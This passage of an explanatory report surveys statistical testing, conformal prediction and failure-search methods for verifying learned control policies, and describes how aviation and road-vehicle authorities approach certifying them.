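The method is easy to apply to learned policies because it only requires running the network with the system it controls, without equations for the system's dynamics or access to the network's internals. *PyDSMC* (2025), for example, presents a tool that works through Gymnasium, a common interface for simulated training tasks. But the tester has to assume that the runs are independent, that they follow the same probabilities as real use, and that the policy stays the same. The guarantee covers only runs of the length tested.

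A plain count of violations loses useful information because it treats a run that misses a wall by a centimetre the same as one that misses it by ten metres. *Risk Verification* criticises earlier methods for this and also measures how robustly a controller meets its specification.

### Training a policy until it passes

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, put statistical model checking inside the training loop:

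1. Choose a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and any disturbances.
2. Improve the policy on those scenarios with an evolutionary strategy, which tries random changes to the network's numbers and moves towards the ones that score better.
3. Test the result on fresh random scenarios. If it fails any, add those scenarios to the set and return to the second step.

Training stops when a policy passes the test. The policy is then certified, with 99 per cent confidence, to violate its specification in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. The specification can include a minimum score as well as safety.

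Curcio and colleagues used simulated walking, running and swimming robots. They first tested 25 policies that other researchers had trained with standard methods, checking only whether the robot stayed in a healthy state. Six passed. The other 19 may still fail only rarely, because a single failure was enough to reject a policy. For example, a policy that fails on average once in 200 runs meets the 1 per cent limit but has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

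The new policies met both the safety and the score requirements. On the humanoid robot, the hardest task, the certified minimum score was 12,240, higher than the best average among the published methods compared, which was 11,888. On a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505, well below the best published average of 10,133. Six further tasks rewarded speed but also set a speed limit. SMC-ES produced a policy with no recorded violations on each of the six, while none of the eight competing methods averaged zero violations on more than one.

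The drawback is computing time. Training the humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 processor-hours, while the rival methods needed roughly 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

A loop like this gives bad policies several chances to pass by luck, but Curcio and colleagues' proof covers only the final test. If each of ten bad candidates had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10 per cent. This hardly matters here, because each certified policy had to pass well over 1,000 runs in a row, and a policy that violates the specification in 1 per cent of scenarios would do that less than once in 20,000 attempts.

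A bigger problem is that Curcio and colleagues call the policies "formally verified" and write that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", although the certificate allows it to fall from one starting state in 100. They explain that the stronger claim cannot be established in general because no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable policy exists when the dynamics are nonlinear and the uncertainty is continuous. They repeated the experiments with 1 per cent random noise in the sensors and motors and again obtained certified policies, but left tests on physical robots to future work.

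### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past measurements to set a limit that the next measurement will probably meet. Suppose engineers record the smallest gap to the car in front on each of 99 trips. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that the smallest gap on the next trip will be no less than the fifth smallest in the record. If that value is 4 m, the engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the car will stay at least 4 m behind the one in front on the next trip.

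If all 100 trips, including the next one, come from the same conditions, the next trip's gap is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the limit unless it is among the five smallest.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. Each of $K$ past cases gets a score, with higher scores for worse results. To allow a failure probability of $\delta$, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

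$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the limit. The rule needs no assumption about the network or about the shape of the data. It needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely.

This method still needs many trips to certify very small failure probabilities. To promise 99.9 per cent from 99 trips, the engineers would need a 100th score but have only 99, so the method returns an infinite limit, which is useless. A failure probability of one in a billion requires almost a billion trips. The 95 per cent is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the true figure may be lower if the 99 trips happen to be unusually easy. Lindemann and colleagues note that stronger versions give a guarantee for the particular set of past cases used.

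Conformal prediction is especially useful for components that nobody can specify exactly. Suppose a network predicts where pedestrians will be in one second, and its error has a 95 per cent chance of staying below 0.6 m. A planner can then keep an extra 0.6 m away from each predicted position. Lindemann and colleagues survey controllers that use such limits, and monitors that predict during a run whether the system is about to break its specification.

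### When the conditions change

Results from both methods apply only to the conditions that produced the data. Suppose a driving policy crashes on half of its trips on wet roads and never on dry ones. If only one test trip in 1,000 is wet, the overall crash rate is 0.05 per cent, and the policy has a 61 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trips without a crash. After such a run, the developers would correctly report a crash rate below 0.3 per cent. In a region where 30 per cent of trips are wet, the same policy would crash on 15 per cent of all trips.

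If the developers can limit how much conditions will change, a weaker guarantee still holds. When no situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.3 per cent becomes 3 per cent. In the example, wet roads became 300 times as common, so the corrected bound would be 90 per cent.

A low failure rate on random inputs gives no protection against an opponent who can make a rare situation occur every time, as attackers did against KataGo.

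Marzari and colleagues also stress that a trained policy shapes the states it encounters. Retraining can therefore lead the system into situations that never came up in the old tests, even if the roads and the other drivers stay the same. Conformal limits have the same weakness. If a car starts to drive closer to pedestrians, they may move differently, and the recorded prediction errors no longer apply.

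### Searching for failures on purpose

Most random tests cover ordinary situations. A tester who wants to know only whether a failure is possible can search for one directly. Jain and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline for this in 2025.

The first stage, fuzzing, looks for an unsafe run. It starts in a random permitted state and lets the policy choose every action. When an action has several possible outcomes, the search picks the one that seems closest to a bad state. For the truck on its line, it would tend to pick outcomes where braking fails. If several outcomes seem equally close, it can look further ahead before choosing.

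The second stage checks whether another policy could have avoided the failure. The third searches for the fault, the decision after which the failure could no longer be ruled out. It works backwards along the run, so the program can reuse what it has already established about later states.

Jain and colleagues tried five versions of the search on 13 kinds of task, including block stacking, sliding-tile puzzles, truck driving and pole balancing. Each version ran 1,000 times on every pair of task and policy. Where actions had uncertain outcomes, the guided searches found many more unsafe runs than random sampling did. Looking ahead without a limit worked best but took by far the most time.

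TarjanSafe, the paper's best method for deciding safety, found a fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and nearly always only one. A run that begins in a safe state and ends in a bad one must contain a fault, so in the remaining 14 per cent, either the failure was unavoidable from the start or the analysis did not finish.

They also asked whether changing at most one decision in any run could make a policy safe, which shows how easy a failure would be to repair. One change was not enough for a considerable share of the avoidable failures.

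TarjanSafe can be very slow on some problems. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) constructed tasks in which it re-examines the same states along every possible path. With 20 layers, such a task has 42 states but more than a million paths. Working backwards from all the bad states, the method used to compute a shield, avoids this repetition but ran out of memory on the test problems.

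The new algorithm, iPI, starts with one policy, marks the states it finds to be unsafe and changes only the decisions that lead to them. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions. It classified almost all the test states as safe or unsafe within a second. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier tasks and exponentially faster on safe states in a version of the game Flappy Bird.

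Guided search does not always beat random testing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the evaluation of the fuzzing tool MDPFuzz and found that guided search found more faults in every task except landing a simulated spacecraft, where random testing did equally well. A simpler version of the tool found 175 per cent more faults than the full version on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

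### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

One unsafe run refutes the claim that a policy is safe. Anyone can replay the run to check that it follows the model's rules, regardless of how the search found it. A search can show that a policy is safe only by covering every run, as Haque and colleagues did for Leela in three-piece chess endgames.

None of the five searches found an unsafe run in Jain and colleagues' block-stacking tasks. The policies may be safe on those tasks, or the searches may have missed the unsafe runs. The measure of distance to a bad state is a heuristic, and a state it rates as far from danger may be one bad decision away from it.

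The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply when fuzzing finds no failure, because the rule requires random runs and fuzzing chooses outcomes deliberately. For the same reason, finding a failure this way does not show that failures are common. If a truck passes the end of its line only after its brakes fail ten times in a row, and each braking attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, the run that shows the policy is unsafe has a probability of one in 10 billion.

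### When is a failure rate enough?

For many applications, the buyer needs only a measured failure rate. If a warehouse robot drops one parcel in 2,000, its owner can compare the cost of broken parcels with the cost of human packers. A proof that the robot never drops a parcel would be little more useful and probably impossible. How often the system is used also matters. An upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate per trip may reassure one passenger, but a fleet could still have up to 3,000 failures in a day of a million trips.

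A measured failure rate can reveal problems that a proof misses. Tests on a real car include the effects of any worn brakes or bad sensors, even if nobody modeled them. But a proof covers every case in its model, including those too rare to appear in any practical test.

One reachable failure defeats a claim about a policy if the claim is that the policy never fails, if an attacker can cause the failure, or if a single failure would be catastrophic and the acceptable failure rate is too low to test. As an example of the attacker case, a software agent that reveals a password in response to one particular message has a tiny failure rate on ordinary messages, but that rate no longer matters once the message is public.

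In some systems, engineers can prove safety under certain assumptions and then measure how often one of them fails. The proof for the guarded car assumes that the measured gap is within 1 m of the true one. If engineers test the sensor on 30,000 random trips and never see a larger error, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that this assumption fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If the other assumptions hold, collisions are at least that rare, however badly the network drives. But the figure applies only to trips like those in the test, and showing a rate below one in a billion this way would take 3 billion trips.

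## What do certification authorities accept?

In aviation, even a manufacturer with a verified guard and thousands of good test runs needs permission before anyone may fly passengers with the system. An authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants that permission if it decides the evidence is good enough for the particular product and use.

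A mathematical certificate and an approval can exist without each other. Bak and Tran's proof about the ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs holds under its assumptions, but it doesn't authorize anyone to install them. Airliners also run a lot of approved software that nobody has fully proved correct. An authority can withdraw an approval after an accident, but the accident doesn't invalidate a correct proof.

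### Approval of conventional flight software

The normal route for software is DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that both certification authorities accept it as the means of showing that airborne software complies with the rules.

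DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to how badly its failure could affect the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The standard calls for evidence that the developers wrote down the right requirements, implemented them and looked properly for mistakes. It relies on this evidence instead of setting a failure rate for each level because nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing.

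Most of that evidence depends on tracing. Suppose a requirement says that the aircraft must warn the pilot when it is below 10,000 feet and flying faster than 250 knots. A programmer implements it like this:

```
if altitude < 10000 and speed > 250:
    warn()
```

At the higher levels, the developers must be able to go from the requirement to these lines and back again. A requirement without code is a missing feature, and code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. Level A also needs tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests here:

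| Altitude | Speed | Warning | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft | 260 knots | yes | The warning works |
| 11,000 ft | 260 knots | no | Altitude matters |
| 9,000 ft | 240 knots | no | Speed matters |

If the programmer had typed "at or below" instead of "below", all three tests would still pass. A test at exactly 10,000 feet would catch the error, but only if someone thought to write it.

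### Where a proof can replace a test

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer use a proof for some of the objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. If altitudes go up to 50,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, both in whole numbers, the warning has about 30 million possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them, including an altitude of exactly 10,000 feet.

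The developer must show that the proof method is sound and that its assumptions hold. If the proof is about the source code, the developer also needs evidence that the compiled program behaves the same way. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code cannot reveal a badly connected sensor. Aviation authorities already have a way to give credit for proofs, at least for software with precise requirements.

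### Why tracing breaks down for trained weights

Now suppose a network learns to give the speed warning from examples. One of its weights might be 0.37, and nobody could say which part of the requirement it implements. If the altitude limit changed to 12,000 feet, retraining might alter every weight. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) makes the general point that the machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

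Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs the network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function, and every input passes through all of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. A network with random weights would score the same. DO-178C also has no requirements for the training data or the learning process, a gap that the FAA (2024) listed among the obstacles to certifying AI.

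A proof may still be possible without a trace. The speed warning has a precise requirement and only two inputs, so a verifier could check the whole network against that requirement without knowing what any weight means. It would probably find errors close to the two limits. But people mostly want networks for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image, where no one has the precise requirement for the pixels that both tracing and proof need.

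### What the new rules cover

EASA replaces tracing through code with learning assurance. The developer has to show that errors in the data and training have been found and corrected, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. The developer must also keep records linking each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. To meet one objective, the developer must provide measurable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. A research project described in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* looked for practical ways to provide such limits, and to show that data are representative and models robust.

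EASA also sorts applications by how much they leave to the machine. In the scheme that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions.)

By late 2026, none of this had become a finished set of rules for learned policies:

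| Document | Status | Learning methods | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, not yet final | Supervised and unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's guidance, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026 for comment | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |
| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised, with no learning in service | Software level C and below |
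| FAA roadmap of 2024 | In use, case by case | Trained models that stay fixed in service, at first | Starts with less critical functions |

The first EASA document is a step towards binding rules, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal for the separate branches of aviation was still to come. The other document, Proposed Issue 03, is technical guidance that already covers reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August, but a developer can't treat it as a settled route to approval.

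In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA would at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and would not accept any in software or hardware at levels A or B.

SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their joint standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

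These exclusions matter because many of the best-known learned policies, including AlphaZero and the spacecraft docking controllers, come from reinforcement learning. Excluding such policies makes more sense when the evidence is about the training process than when it is a proof about the finished network, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone trained the network. In supervised learning, an assessor can inspect the labelled examples before training begins. A policy that learns by trial and error produces much of its own data, and its developers specify a reward instead of the right answers.

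A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning and then copy it into a second policy by supervised learning, as VIPER does. The copy would arguably fit the wording of the draft standard, but an assessor would still need a reason to accept the first policy's actions as correct labels.

### Process or finished product?

The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants requirements and evidence about six characteristics of the deployed system: the precision of its outputs, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

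This is closer to how a verifier works, which also examines the finished network. Proof could directly supply some of the evidence, such as a limit on sensitivity. Expected error is an average over real conditions, so the developer has to measure it.

Some people in the industry think even this exaggerates the difference between learned and conventional software. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who says developers should verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever technology it uses. That works well when developers can state and test the feature's correct behaviour. But it doesn't explain what should replace coverage and tracing at the higher levels, where testing behaviour alone cannot establish the required reliability. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* takes the opposite view on method, saying that the safety of such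 systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

### Credit for proofs and guards

Neither authority requires a formal proof about a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) states that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods to use for these objectives. A developer can offer a proof but has to persuade the authority to accept it.

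Formal verifiers have settled many questions about image classifiers with far more than a few thousand neurons, though only for very small changes to each picture. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical form of certification, is therefore too pessimistic when it says, as a general rule, that formal verification becomes intractable above that size. Newcomb and Ochoa give a better reason for caution in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. They reviewed 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that few had validated their methods in the real world. They also found the familiar difficulty with large models.

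The relevant aviation standard for guards is ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance. Runtime assurance suits learned policies because DO-178C and DO-333 already cover the conventional software in the guard.

But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow less assurance for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. A manufacturer that wanted credit for a guard would probably have to show, in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, that the guard catches the component's dangerous failures.

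A published standard doesn't settle that argument either, because an authority must accept it for a given purpose. In November 2026 the FAA accepted a different ASTM standard, F3264-25, as a way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. Manufacturers may still propose other methods. The FAA's decision covers subjects such as structural strength and stall behaviour, so it doesn't approve runtime assurance in general.

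### The search for an approved policy

The clearest case in aviation is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, which put the function at level D.

Level D also avoids some of the hardest problems. At that level, DO-178C requires neither coverage measurements nor tracing down to the source code, so the developers had less to replace. They gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

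- a description of the network and the conditions in which it is meant to work
- an account of the training data, how Collins collected them and how it trained the network
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the function

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say that this project demonstrated that learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes. However, they report only that the FAA approved an issue paper, a document recording which evidence would show that the network complies with the rules. That is an important step, but they do not report approval of a finished product.

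They also do not mention a formal proof among the evidence. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, its testers presumably have a reference answer to compare it with, which they would lack for a policy that performs a new task.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, predicted that runway-overrun warning systems would be approved first, followed by traffic detection systems. Both inform the pilot but don't fly the aircraft. None of these accounts reports a learned decision policy approved for use in an aircraft.

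ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, comes closest in one respect, because a computer produced its decision policy too. It did so by optimizing a large lookup table against a model of aircraft encounters, and an engineer can look up the advice for any entry in that table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites the performance standards that RTCA published for the family in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. These standards are not an approval of the neural networks that Katz and colleagues analysed, which were a prototype for compressing the table.

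Decision aids on the ground can enter service with much less public evidence. The FAA has been trying out SMART, an AI-enabled tool that suggests routes to airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports a complaint by members of Congress that the FAA expanded the tool nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. At a hearing on 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, named no specific benchmarks for the expansion. He argued that SMART is safe because it is separate from the systems that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and because controllers keep their authority. If that separation holds, a bad suggestion may waste fuel or time without causing a collision, but the separation is little evidence of how good the suggestions are.

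### Road vehicles and safety cases

Car makers rely more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for one. It lists hazards and questions that the argument should address but sets no minimum number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use, and also calls for the developer to bring the evidence together in an argument.

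A proof can be one piece of such a case. For the guarded car, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The guard prevents collisions with the car in front whenever the model holds | Formal proof |
| The installed guard is the one in the proof | Inspection and software records |
| The measured gap is within 1 m of the true one | 30,000 random test trips |
| Cars in front brake no harder than 8 m/s² | Brake measurements and a limit on where the car may drive |
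| The maker will notice if an assumption stops holding | Monitoring of cars in use |

A safety case can support each claim with the kind of evidence that suits it. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a safety case can look complete while leaving out a hazard, and no checker can confirm the whole argument mechanically as it could a proof. Its reliability depends heavily on how independent and sceptical the assessors are.

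The United Nations rules on automated driving, which many countries use for vehicle approval, combine such arguments with specific requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane, says when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in. Provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

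$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the time needed to react within 0.35 s and then brake at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s it comes to 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The regulation thus excludes crashes that hard braking could not have prevented, much as Jain and colleagues separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

A rule this exact could serve as a specification for a proof, but the regulation relies on track tests, road tests and an audit of the maker's safety documents. It also requires reporting once the cars are in use. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021. The approval covered a whole driving system, so it does not show that the authority accepted a learned policy for the driving decisions. UN regulators have since drafted wider rules for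 automated driving, again centred on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no federal approval before sale.

The European Union's AI Act adds general duties for high-risk systems, but their start dates have changed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act applies to aircraft and cars mainly through changes to the laws for those sectors. EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so for an aircraft maker the details will come from aviation law.

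Safety cases are also part of the debate about general-purpose AI. In September 2026, OpenAI called for them as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. In such a case, the developer argues, without a formal proof, that a model cannot cause serious harm or that safeguards would prevent it. The argument is based on capability tests, attempts to break the safeguards, and plans for monitoring and stopping the run.
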